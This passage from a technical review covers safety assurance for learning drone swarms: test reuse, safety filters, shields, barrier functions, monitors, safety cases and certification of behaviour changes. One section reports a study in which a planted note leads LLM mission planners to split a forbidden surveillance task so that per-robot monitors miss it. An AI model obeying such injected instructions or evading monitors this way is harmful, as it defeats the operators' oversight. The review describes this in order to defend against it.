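Learning makes failures more likely to cluster, because a drone carries its policy from one mission to the next. If it has learned a bad way of passing its neighbours, it may repeat the mistake until something corrects it. The failure rate also changes as the policy does, so 3,000 missions by a learning fleet may test many different policies for only a few missions each. Testers can avoid this by freezing the policy during the test, but the result then applies only to the frozen version.

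### Reusing old tests after a small change

It seems wasteful to discard 3,000 missions because the drones have widened their spacing by 10 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much an assessor can keep, with self-driving cars as the example. An old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the required safety level at 95% confidence. This figure already relies on strong prior evidence that the design is safe. The number of miles the new version has to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

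| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one because the calculation is deliberately cautious. It replaces the prior evidence about the old design with a weaker belief that the new version compares well with it, and assumes the worst case that this belief allows. Old missions therefore do little to reduce the testing needed unless the developer has another reason, such as a proof, to think the change is harmless. A record of steady improvement is not enough because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, any single update can still make things worse.

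Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar mathematics to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levels off. They leave software changes to future work, so their analysis does not cover a swarm that learns through the seasons, whose software and conditions change together.

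Old tests are also hard to reuse if the records are vague. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that records which note a failure but not its type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For the bridge drones, a record would have to distinguish a missed danger from an unnecessary swerve and include the policy that each of the 20 drones was running.

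For small changes within fixed bounds, a developer could instead test the extremes, such as the narrowest and widest spacing. This works only if the risk is highest at the extremes. In the line of hovering drones, a mixture of wide and narrow gaps caused the trouble. An automated search can look for bad combinations inside the bounds, and the developer can rerun any it finds after every change. Rerunning them takes little effort, but it catches only known kinds of failure and gives no failure rate.

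### Testing only the part that stays fixed

A proof about a fixed safety layer can stay valid while the policy changes, but test results are harder to carry over because the policy determines which situations the layer encounters. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about cars, where learning in the main driving software changes which failures the safety system has to handle.

Suppose the layer fails once in every 10,000 interventions. A policy that needs it once in ten missions will have a collision about once in 100,000 missions. With the same layer, a policy that has learned to rely on it 50 times per mission, much as the robots in earlier experiments relied on collision avoidance, will have one about once in 200 missions. This assumes that the second policy's interventions are no harder than the first's. If they are harder, its collisions will be more frequent.

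*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) tested a fixed collision filter in simulation, together with software that assigns drones to positions, under random conditions not used in designing the system. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, or about 1 in 4,200. Most of the overlaps happened in traffic jams, where the filter can run out of safe moves, and some ways of assigning positions caused more jams than others. A swarm that learned a new way to divide its work could therefore make the same filter less safe.

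The developer can allow for this by counting interventions as well as missions. If tests measure what fraction of the layer's interventions fail, an adaptation bound can limit how often a policy may need the layer, and the drones can report when they approach that limit. The tests still have to include crowded situations, because a layer that handles thousands of isolated encounters may fail when 20 drones converge on the same pier.

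## Safety filters and monitors tested on swarms

Runtime assurance lets the rest of the swarm learn while a safety layer stays fixed. The untrusted controller proposes an action, a trusted checker predicts its effect, and a backup takes over if the action would break a safety limit.

### Taking over in time

The checker has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose one of the bridge drones flies at 2 metres per second towards a hovering neighbour and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so it has to start braking 2 metres away to keep the 1-metre minimum. If the checker takes half a second to react, the drone covers another metre, so the checker has to start reacting when the drones are 3 metres apart.

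In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the drone most of the time, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. Other designs, often called safety filters, keep the complex controller in charge but correct its actions, for example by cutting a speed of 1 metre per second to 0.67.

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, was for unmanned aircraft and explained how to give an aviation authority evidence that an aircraft with a complex function will fly safely. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft systems more generally and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring complex functions at design time. Nagarajan,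 Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

The complex function can be an off-the-shelf product not developed to aerospace standards. ASTM's keywords for the 2021 edition include "adaptive" and "reinforcement learning". But ASTM requires the runtime assurance components to meet design assurance requirements, so the developer still has to do the traditional work for the checker and the backup. The standard also covers how to set the safe boundaries, which is harder for a swarm because each drone's boundary shifts as its neighbours move.

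### Shields for robots that learn together

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues put a checker called a shield between the learners and their environment to make reinforcement learning safe for groups of robots. In their example, two robots in a row of six squares earn 10 points for reaching an end and lose 1 for colliding. The penalty alone can't prevent every collision, because the robots have to explore. If one robot stays where it is and its neighbour tries to move into the same square, the shield makes the neighbour stay too and deducts a point.

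Before learning starts, the team builds the shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment. For the two robots, the model needs only the distance between them and how each move changes it. A program models the problem as a game between the environment and the robots, and finds every situation from which the robots can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any joint action that leads outside this set, including moves that are harmless now but leave no safe move later.

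ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields with two learning algorithms on six problems, each set in a grid world or a navigation environment. The shields kept the robots safe throughout learning without making the learned policies worse. But the safety guarantee depends on the rough model. If a gust can carry a drone two squares and the model allows for only one, the shield may approve an unsafe move.

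A single shield for a whole swarm soon becomes too large to compute, because state explosion limits shields as it limits model checking. Factored shielding instead uses several shields, each covering part of the area, and robots join or leave a shield as they cross its border. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), later researchers extended this to dynamic shields. Others found that only some robots need to use the backup policy at a given moment, although their shield was still centralised.

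### A speed limit that depends on the gap

A control barrier function is a barrier function that a filter uses to limit a drone's actions. Its sign is the opposite of the barrier functions' in the proofs about neural policies, so its value, h, is positive in safe situations and zero at the boundary of safety. The filter allows any action that doesn't make h fall too fast.

For two drones a distance d apart, with a minimum distance D, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, give the simple version

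h = d² − D²

and the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate constant that the designer chooses. Suppose two of the bridge drones are 3 metres apart, the minimum is 1 metre and α is 1 per second. Then h is 9 − 1 = 8. If the drones close at speed c, d shrinks at c, so h changes at −2dc = −6c. The condition becomes

−6c ≥ −8, so c ≤ 1.33 metres per second

If the drones share the limit equally, each may fly towards the other at up to 0.67 metres per second. The limit tightens as they approach:

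| Gap | Highest closing speed | Share of each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

Drones that start more than 1 metre apart therefore never get closer than that, provided they can change speed instantly and always measure the gap exactly. As in the three-bay proof, this holds whatever policy the drones learn. If the policy outputs an action that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted action.

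Sharing responsibility for avoiding collisions equally works only if the neighbour does its half. If the neighbour has a faulty filter and flies at 1.5 metres per second, the closing speed can reach 2.17 metres per second even though the first drone is obeying its own limit. At a gap of 1 metre, the first drone's filter would only stop it from approaching, so the neighbour could still hit it. Because obstacles don't cooperate, Zhang and colleagues give the drone full responsibility for avoiding them. A designer could treat drones with unknown software the same way, but flight would be slower.

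### What half a second does

Now suppose the filters use distances that are half a second old. The drones start from a hover 3 metres apart and fly towards each other as fast as their filters allow. After half a second they are 2.33 metres apart, but the filters still use 3 metres and permit a closing speed of 1.33 metres per second. The correct limit at 2.33 metres is 0.95 metres per second, so the drones are closing 40% too fast.

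If the drones continue like this, the gap shrinks to about 99 centimetres before they move apart again. This is only 1 centimetre below the minimum, but it breaks the guarantee, and the size of the breach depends on α. With α at 3 per second, the closing speed limit at a gap of 3 metres is 4 metres per second. At that speed, the drones use up all 2 metres of spare room in half a second and are still closing at 4 metres per second when they reach the minimum.

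A designer can allow for the delay by using the smallest gap that could now exist between the drones. In the first example, the filter would treat a reading of 3 metres as 2.33 metres and permit 0.95 metres per second. This works if the designer knows the longest possible delay, but it makes the drones slower. Real drones also need time to brake, so their filters must account for speed as well as distance.

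### Barrier functions that a network learns

Formulas like this become hard to write when motors have limits and each drone has many neighbours. Zhang and colleagues point out that the conditions for all the pairs, taken together, may leave a drone with no permitted action. In their simulations, a hand-written filter with α at 0.1 was about as safe as their own method, but few drones reached their goals. With α at 1, the filter required more than the motors could deliver, and safety fell.

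GCBF+, a system by Zhang and colleagues, trains one neural network to act as the barrier function and another to fly the drones. The networks take in each drone's neighbours within a sensing radius, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues proved that a barrier function of this kind keeps a swarm of any size safe if the function meets its conditions and the swarm starts in a safe state.

Training penalises the network for violating those conditions in the sampled situations, but the network may still violate them in others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally checking whether the network always meets the conditions is difficult, if not impossible.

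The system was trained with eight drones and tested with up to 1,024. In two environments with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the drones reached their goals without a collision. Across the tests with more than 1,000 drones, over 80% reportedly avoided collisions. These are good results for such crowded simulations, but with 1,024 drones, even a 98% success rate allows about 20 failures per run.

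The team also flew small Crazyflie drones. Six of them swapped places without a collision in all 32 trials, and eight trials with added obstacles also succeeded. If the 32 trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9%. A laptop calculated the drones' commands, and the obstacle readings were simulated from their positions.

In GCBF+, each drone's safety depends on the other drones using the policy from training. If one drone keeps learning, the assumption about it on which its neighbours' networks were trained no longer holds. A hand-written filter avoids this problem as long as every drone keeps it, which is a strong reason to prefer such a filter when its formula is manageable.

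### Eight drones outdoors

Phillips and colleagues tested another kind of checker outdoors, with GPS errors, wind and cheap radios. Their eight identical drones each carried a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and followed this procedure:

1. Every half second, a drone calculates a box containing every position and speed it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
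3. A drone that receives a box checks that it hasn't expired, then looks for an overlap with its own.
4. If the boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The box is deliberately too large so that it includes everywhere the drone might go. A quick calculation gives a very large box and many false alarms. The program therefore repeats the calculation in smaller time steps, which shrinks the box, until time runs out.

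To test this, the team had the drones track a target on the ground and then ordered them all to fly to the same point, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and avoided them all. The total counts each drone's flight separately, so six flights of the full eight-drone swarm account for 48 of the 140, and a single order may have produced several of the detections.

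A complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, and the radio broadcast took 300 to 500 of those. Calculating the box was much faster. In the first phase it took up to 16 milliseconds, over the limit of 5, because the program started another round whenever any time remained. The team fixed this by predicting how long the next round would take. By their estimate, the onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones, but the radio network would fail long before the swarm reached that size.

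Radio communication was already unreliable with eight drones, which received only about 60% of the messages they should have. The longest delays were just under a second in the first phase but between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds in the second. Under the speed limit calculated earlier, two drones closing at 1.33 metres per second would cover 3.7 metres in 2.8 seconds, which is more than the gap between them.

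Phillips and colleagues deal with lost messages by sending them repeatedly. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%, so at least one arrives 99% of the time. This assumes that losses are independent, which would not hold if a bridge pier blocked the signal for several messages in a row.

The five messages also have to arrive before the collision. Sending them takes four intervals, and the team's published formula sets the interval at (delay + 4 seconds) / 4. But a delay uses up some of the four seconds, so by the team's own definitions the interval should be (4 seconds − delay) / 4. A designer who used the published formula would have the drones check less often as the radio delay increased. For a delay of 2.8 seconds, the corrected formula shortens the interval from 1.7 seconds to 0.3, but the fifth message still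 arrives with no time left to brake.

This is the strongest physical evidence so far that a decentralised checker can work on a small outdoor swarm. It is weaker evidence about learning, since the drones had no learned controller and the danger came from one kind of bad order. The checker allowed for a position error of 1.5 metres, so the boxes around two bridge drones hovering 1.2 metres apart would always overlap. The bridge fleet would need much more accurate positioning to use this method.

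### Rules that only the group can break

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) point out that Simplex and similar systems protect a single machine. Some rules apply only to the group. The bridge operator might allow any drone to cross above the road, but no more than three at once. If four drones cross at once, each drone's own monitor still reports no violation.

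One system monitors surveillance swarms in which large language models plan the mission and ordinary controllers fly the robots. In the main test, the robots were forbidden to compile a complete profile of a protected site. An attacker planted a note with instructions for the planners to divide the work, so one robot recorded coordinates while the others collected images, communications data and access routes. Each task was allowed by itself, and the robots' own monitors detected no violations. The mission-level monitor combined their reports, identified the robots involved and detected three violations: the complete profile, too much total radio transmission, and an unauthorised entry into a sensitive zone.

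The monitor can return "unknown" as well as "violation" or "no violation". It numbers the reports to detect gaps and uses a separate clock to detect when a robot stops reporting. When the team deleted a report or jammed a robot, a simpler central monitor wrongly returned "no violation" three times, while the team's monitor returned "unknown" each time. In 500 randomised missions with a report missing, the simpler monitor always missed the violation, and the team's monitor never wrongly returned "no violation".

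All of this happened in software:

| Part of the system | Tests the team ran | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missions and monitors | Simulations in Python | Large trials with physical robots |
| Robot software | Four programs exchanging messages through ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework | A single connected path from ROS 2 through the message network to the monitor |
| Flight | Four simulated copters running ArduPilot | Flights by real aircraft |
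| Message network | 1,000 events through working message servers, with none lost | Use with physical robots |
| Theory | One group rule, checked with an existing monitoring program | A full proof that the monitor combines reports correctly |

Kekatos and colleagues say their perfect scores come from controlled tests and don't measure accuracy in service. The design assumes that a manipulated planner can't falsify a robot's reports, and a long enough wait between tasks would put some reports outside the monitor's time window. Treating silence as a fault after 2 seconds caused about 2.9 false alerts per mission. A 10-second limit caused none, but jamming then took about 9 seconds to detect.

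The mission-level monitor doesn't steer the robots, so it is easy to add to an existing swarm, but somebody has to decide what happens after it reports "violation" or "unknown". A warning may also come too late to prevent harm, because the monitor detects a forbidden combination only after a robot has completed it.

### Whether the learner still matters

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states the aim of runtime assurance, which is to build an architecture that prevents any unexpected behavior by a learned component from affecting the system's safety. If this works, a certifier could approve the filter without assessing the learned component.

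This works for one limit at a time, and only while the filter's assumptions hold. The learner's actions affect whether several of them do. If it sends the drones under a steel deck where GPS is poor, a measured gap of 1.2 metres may actually be 0.9. Designers can add a margin for sensor error, as Phillips and colleagues do, but the margin has to be large enough for the places where the learner sends the drones. The certifier therefore needs either a limit on where the drones may go or a sensor that reports when its readings are unreliable.

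If each drone in the bridge fleet stopped whenever it missed a message from another drone, it would hardly ever move. With 40% of messages missing, it would receive messages from all 19 others in only about one round in 16,000. If it stopped only after missing five messages in a row from the same drone, there would still be an 18% chance at any moment that it had to stop. Counting only the four nearest drones reduces this to 4%. But the learner sets how many drones work close together, so it also affects how often the fleet has to stop.

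A backup manoeuvre that is safe for one drone can endanger the next. Suppose two drones fly in line at 2 metres per second, 1.5 metres apart. If the leader brakes to a stop and the follower brakes just as hard half a second later, the follower travels a metre further and stops 50 centimetres behind the leader. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues guard against this kind of problem by allowing only moves after which the robots can all still stay safe. GCBF+ does something similar during training, but most of its tests use a look-ahead of only about one second.

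Filters can also stop a swarm from finishing its work. When two drones meet at a pier, their filters may keep them from moving closer while their policies keep steering them straight ahead. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, fewer drones reached their goals as the space became more crowded, probably because of such deadlocks. Another method, which learned from rewards, got almost all of its drones to their goals but with many more collisions. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a planner to resolve deadlocks. A certifier would have to examine the planner too, because drones that hover until their batteries run out are also unsafe.

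Most of the filters described here deal only with collisions. If the bridge drones learn to save time by skipping the joints between spans, they may miss a dangerous crack without ever coming near one another. Designers can add filters or mission-level monitors for other hazards, but someone must identify each hazard and define it in terms the system can measure. Extra limits can also conflict, for instance when a drone has to leave the airspace above the road but its neighbours block the way out.

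ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalize a learner when the filter blocks its actions. This is one way to discourage the learner from relying on the filter, because such reliance would give the filter more chances to fail.

### Collision avoidance can destroy the group behaviour

Taylor, Luzzi and Nowzari (2019) studied how collision avoidance affects a simulated swarm meant to form a rotating ring (*On the Effects of Collision Avoidance on Emergent Swarm Behavior*). Each robot is attracted to where the others were a short time earlier. If robots can pass through one another, the ring forms easily, with some moving clockwise and others anticlockwise. They then made collisions destructive, limited the robots' acceleration and added a force that pushes nearby robots apart.

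With 12 robots, a force setting of 0.15 was too weak to prevent frequent crashes, which kept the ring from forming. At 0.3 the robots formed a ring without crashing, but at 4 they avoided one another so strongly that they scattered. In another test, a method that steers robots aside without changing their speed worked with at most about 25 robots. Barrier functions, the basis of the speed limit above, also disrupted the ring, although the team left a full analysis of them for later.

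The ring was most orderly when avoidance was barely strong enough to prevent collisions. Taylor and colleagues call this the edge of safety and suggest choosing settings there. In a swarm that adapts, a learner that can change the avoidance settings and is rewarded for how well the group does its task will tend to move towards this edge, where a small further change causes crashes. The avoidance settings therefore belong in the fixed layer, with some margin.

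Taylor and colleagues looked for the limit of safe settings by calculating the worst-case encounter between two robots, and then among three. They expected the worst case for two robots to be a head-on approach at full speed. With three, the avoidance force adds to the danger because one robot can push another above its normal speed and into the path of the third. Settings based on the three-robot case prevented almost all crashes in simulations of 20 robots, but the team could not guarantee safety and left encounters among more than three robots for later work.

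Taylor and colleagues conclude that engineers should design collision avoidance and group behaviour together. This is sensible for a swarm with a fixed behaviour, but it undermines the main reason to use a filter on a swarm that learns. If the avoidance is tailored to one group behaviour, the developer has to retest the two together whenever the swarm learns a new one.

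## Safety cases and the approval of behaviour changes

A developer who has flight tests, proofs, simulations and a safety filter must still show an assessor how, together, they support the claim that the swarm is safe. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for the smallest ones. When the swarm changes its behaviour, this structure helps the assessor find the evidence that needs replacing.

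### From a claim to its evidence

Many developers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe. Part of a case for the bridge drones might contain these elements:

| Element | Bridge drones |
|---|---|
| Main claim | No two drones come within 1 metre of each other |
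| Context | Daylight, wind up to 8 metres per second, 20 drones with the same software |
| Strategy | Add up everything that can reduce the gap between neighbours |
| Smaller claim | A target spacing of 1.2 metres leaves enough room |
| Assumption | The measured gap is wrong by at most 8 centimetres |
| Evidence | Tests in which gusts pushed neighbours at most 7 centimetres closer together |

An assessor can check the arithmetic: the target spacing is 20 centimetres above the minimum, and errors and gusts use up 15, leaving 5. The argument holds only in its stated context, so if one drone gets different software, the developer has to revisit the safety case even though nothing is wrong with the gust tests.

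Developers can also start from an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The cloakroom swarm in six stages

AMLAS is a process for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published it with argument patterns. It is meant mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples, such as a detector of road signs. In AERoS, Abeywickrama and Wilson kept its six stages but made emergent behaviour the main difficulty instead of learning. For the cloakroom robots, the stages are:

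1. Scope. The team describes the robots, the building and the hazards, such as a blocked route, and considers how one robot's fault could spread through its neighbours.
2. Requirements. The team turns the hazards into measurable limits for the whole swarm.
3. Data. The team decides what each robot can know and what the tests must cover. Robots may exchange data only within 5 metres, for example.
4. Behaviour. Designers write or evolve rules for the individual robots, test the resulting group behaviour and log their reasons.
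5. Verification. The team picks a method for each requirement, such as physical tests for broken wheels and a probabilistic model for robots that stand still too long.
6. Deployment. The team tests the swarm in realistic conditions, with a way to shut all of it down, and records where it behaves differently from before.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The requirements are the most developed part. They set separate limits for normal operation, particular faults and the worst case. For example, the limit on robots standing still rises from 10% in normal operation to 20% in the worst case. A robot within 3 metres of an attendee must move at less than 0.25 metres per second.

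Some of the limits would be hard to test. In normal operation, the swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day. If communication fails in 10% of the robots, the increase in high-impact collisions must be below 0.1%. For a swarm that averages one such collision every two days, a 0.1% increase is one extra collision in 2,000 days.

Abeywickrama and Wilson had one safety engineer review the requirements. They report checking all but one of the requirements in a simulation of their laboratory, but give no measurements. The laboratory is 4 metres square, so every point in it is within 3 metres of a person standing in the middle. A robot there would have to move slowly all the time, so the test couldn't show whether it slows down as it approaches someone.

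They gave examples of data requirements and published the argument pattern for the scoping stage. They described the later stages but did not carry them out for the cloakroom, and they left a complete worked example for future work. Later tests of a cloakroom swarm at four levels provide some of the missing verification, but the swarm broke its fire-exit rule at every level. Hawkins and other researchers have taken AMLAS further by publishing a full safety argument for a wildfire alert system.

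### A test plan the developers can't see

AERoS doesn't cover robots that learn individually. Abeywickrama and Wilson suggest applying AMLAS to these robots. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle learned to reach a goal past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. A separate team wrote the final test plan and kept it from the developers.

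| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials by the separate team | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed the targeted ones, so Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the plans for training and testing. The passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 60.2% result from 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, and many missions may have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5.

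The hidden plan is worth copying for a swarm that changes often, because developers who see the same test after every update may end up training the swarm to pass it.

### Ten questions about the whole swarm

A team can follow all six stages and still overlook a hazard. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, offer ten questions for engineers to answer before deployment:

1. Is this an ethical use of a swarm?
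2. Does it comply with the law?
3. Can someone analyse its failures?
4. Can users intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour?
5. Can a single robot physically harm people, animals or the environment?
6. Can the emergent behaviour do so?
7. Can the way a single robot behaves make the operation unsafe?
8. Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make it unsafe?
9. Can someone hack a single robot?
10. Can someone subvert the behaviour of the swarm?

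Hunt and Hauert apply the list to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but 100 in the same place might do so. An attacker could also mislead the swarm without hacking any robot, by putting fake pollutants in the water.

Hunt and Hauert wrote the list for use before deployment, but the answers can change when the swarm's behaviour does. If the bridge drones learn to fly closer together, an operator's order to stop becomes more dangerous, because a drone that receives it late has less room to brake.

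*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) builds the questions into a process that runs from the first idea to decommissioning. A group that might include local residents, lawyers and regulators can reject the idea at the start. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in use at the time, and their four case studies are fictional, so nobody yet knows how many accidents such a process would prevent.

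### Four ways to keep a case valid

A developer can ask the authority to approve adaptation bounds in advance, so that drones can change their settings within those bounds without further permission. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes widening an approval step by step, as assessors learn more about the risks of each use and context. For the bridge drones, the authority might first approve spacings of 1.4 to 1.6 metres and later allow 1.2 metres.

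Its example is a delivery drone that must not land on a ground robot. If the drone's designer can't model the robot's movements, the designer can instead require the drone to cope with random ones. This is attractive for a swarm whose members learn, but random movement isn't the worst case, because a robot that has learned to prefer the drone's landing spot would be there more often than one moving at random.

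Another option is to test each update offline and release it in stages, first to a few drones and then to the rest. Under AMLAS, the checks for first deployment apply again to every update. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network compressed to fit a small onboard computer. Compression can make the network less accurate, so the developer has to repeat the tests on that computer.

A review may also be necessary when the software hasn't changed. Paterson and colleagues describe a diagnostic aid for prostate cancer whose use revealed hazards that the designers had missed, which prompted a review of the hazard analysis. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes adding oversight of retraining and monitoring for changes in data to aviation certification. Its framework is conceptual and based on documents and interviews. It describes current post-deployment guidance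 as vague or reliant on developers and operators.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, leave the last step of the assessment until the machines are in use. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, explain that each certificate contains several possible guarantees, each with conditions. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument and issue the certificate beforehand. During operation, software checks which conditions hold. A certificate for a bridge drone might allow a spacing of 1.2 metres if both neighbours guarantee to stop within 30 centimetres, and 1.5 metres otherwise.

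*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The tractor and any added sensors report their guarantees to the baler, which works out what it can guarantee for the combination and may lower the top speed. The certificates that set out these guarantees cover only variants that an engineer foresaw. They also require one machine to be responsible for the group, which a swarm lacks unless the developer adds one, such as a ground station.

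In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system checks whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They don't expect the system to certify itself again after leaving those limits. The system has a "safety model" of the limits and a "self model" of its own parts and what they can do.

In their example, a drone must report its status to the operator at least once a second. Its antenna is damaged, and a monitor concludes that the drone can no longer follow this rule. The drone's decision-making program then looks for a safe response. It may find that the antenna can still send but not receive, in which case the drone can carry on. If nothing else works, the drone makes an emergency landing.

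| Method | Who decides | What triggers a new review | Drones with different versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds approved in advance | The authority sets the range, and the drones choose within it | A wish to leave the range, or an assumption that turns out wrong | Acceptable if the evidence covers mixed settings |
| Staged updates | The developer proposes, and an independent assessor or the authority approves | Every update, and any new hazard found in use | Likely during release, so the tests must include mixtures |
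| Conditional certificates | An authorised body approves the conditions, and software checks them | A combination that nobody foresaw | Each drone reports its guarantees, and the group keeps to what the weakest allows |
| Self-certification | The authority sets the limits, and the drone decides whether to continue | The drone can't stay within its limits | Each drone also needs to know its neighbours' versions, because its self model covers only itself |

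A swarm could combine all four approaches. The drones might adjust their spacing within bounds, check their neighbours' guarantees and monitor their own limits, while people approve any change beyond those bounds.

### Twenty drones ask for less space

Suppose the bays of a bridge are 22 metres long. At a spacing of 1.2 metres, 19 drones in a line take up 18 × 1.2 = 21.6 metres, and the twentieth has to wait outside. The drones' learning program finds in simulation that all 20 would fit at a spacing of 1.1 metres. The approved minimum is 1.2 metres, so the drones can't try this and instead send the proposal and their flight data to the developer.

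The main claim, that no two drones come within 1 metre of each other, stays the same. The change affects the smaller claim about target spacing, which the developer can check by calculation. A spacing of 1.1 metres leaves a margin of 10 centimetres, but errors can use up 8 centimetres and gusts another 7. The developer therefore suggests a spacing of 1.15 metres, only in wind below 4 metres per second, where gusts use up 3 centimetres instead of 7. This leaves 15 − 8 − 3 = 4 centimetres, and 20 drones still fit, because the 19 gaps between them take up 19 × 1.15 = 21.85 metres.

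The developer then traces which evidence depends on the old spacing. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues want partly automated tools for this kind of search, but an engineer still has to judge the results.

| Existing evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Proof of the collision filter | Still applies if the gap measurements are as accurate as before |
| Braking and battery tests on single drones | Still apply |
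| Gust tests at 1.2 metres | Need repeating, because each drone is now closer to its neighbours' rotors |
| Missions without a failure at 1.2 metres | Don't establish a failure rate at 1.15 metres |
| Simulated scenarios that once caused failures | Need rerunning with the new spacing |

In the new tests, two drones hover 1.15 metres apart in a netted area. If the air from their rotors pushes them 1 centimetre closer together, 3 centimetres of room remain. The developer reruns the old failures in simulation and searches for new ones, and a separate team adds its own crowded scenarios.

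The tests also count how often the collision filter intervenes. With the filter from the previous section, two drones may approach each other at 0.18 metres per second when they are 1.2 metres apart, but at only 0.14 metres per second when they are 1.15 metres apart. Suppose an update raises the number of interventions from two to six per mission. If the filter fails once in 10,000 interventions, failures rise from 1 in 5,000 missions to about 1 in 1,700. This is still better than a target of 1 in 1,000, but the margin is much smaller.

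An independent assessor reviews the results and approves one exact combination of spacing policy, filter, autopilot, drone model and wind limit. The developer first installs the new version on five of the fleet's 20 drones, which work on a separate span from the other 15. If the two groups flew together, 75 of the fleet's 190 pairs would mix versions. When two such drones were neighbours, the new one would keep closing to 1.15 metres while the old one backed away to 1.2 metres, towards the drone on its other side.

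A hundred missions without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and five drones don't reproduce the crowding of 20. This stage can catch a gross mistake before it reaches the whole fleet, but the assessor has to rely on the earlier tests to find other faults.

Versions can still become mixed later, for instance when a drone running the old version replaces a broken one. Each drone therefore broadcasts its version, and drones running the new version keep 1.2 metres from any neighbour that doesn't report it. A full line can include one old-version drone and still fit, with 5 centimetres to spare. With two in the middle but not next to each other, the line would need 22.05 metres and would not fit.

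The developer also decides in advance when to go back to the old version. One trigger could be a measured gap of 1.08 metres, because the real gap may be only 1 metre if the measurement is off by 8 centimetres. Another could be more than six filter interventions per mission.

Going back to 1.2-metre gaps requires moving the drones in sequence as well as reloading a file. Twenty drones at that spacing need 22.8 metres, which is more than the bay has, so one drone at the end of the line has to leave first. The others then spread out one at a time, starting at the free end, because the drones in the middle would be squeezed together if they all widened their gaps at once. The drones need the same manoeuvre whenever the wind picks up, so they should begin it well before the wind reaches 4 metres per second.

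Returning to an old version is safe only if the developer restores all of it. If the drones have since learned a new way to pass one another, restoring only the old spacing would combine it with a passing rule that nobody has tested it with. The developer therefore needs to store each approved version in full, with its safety case.

### Whether a swarm may approve its own changes

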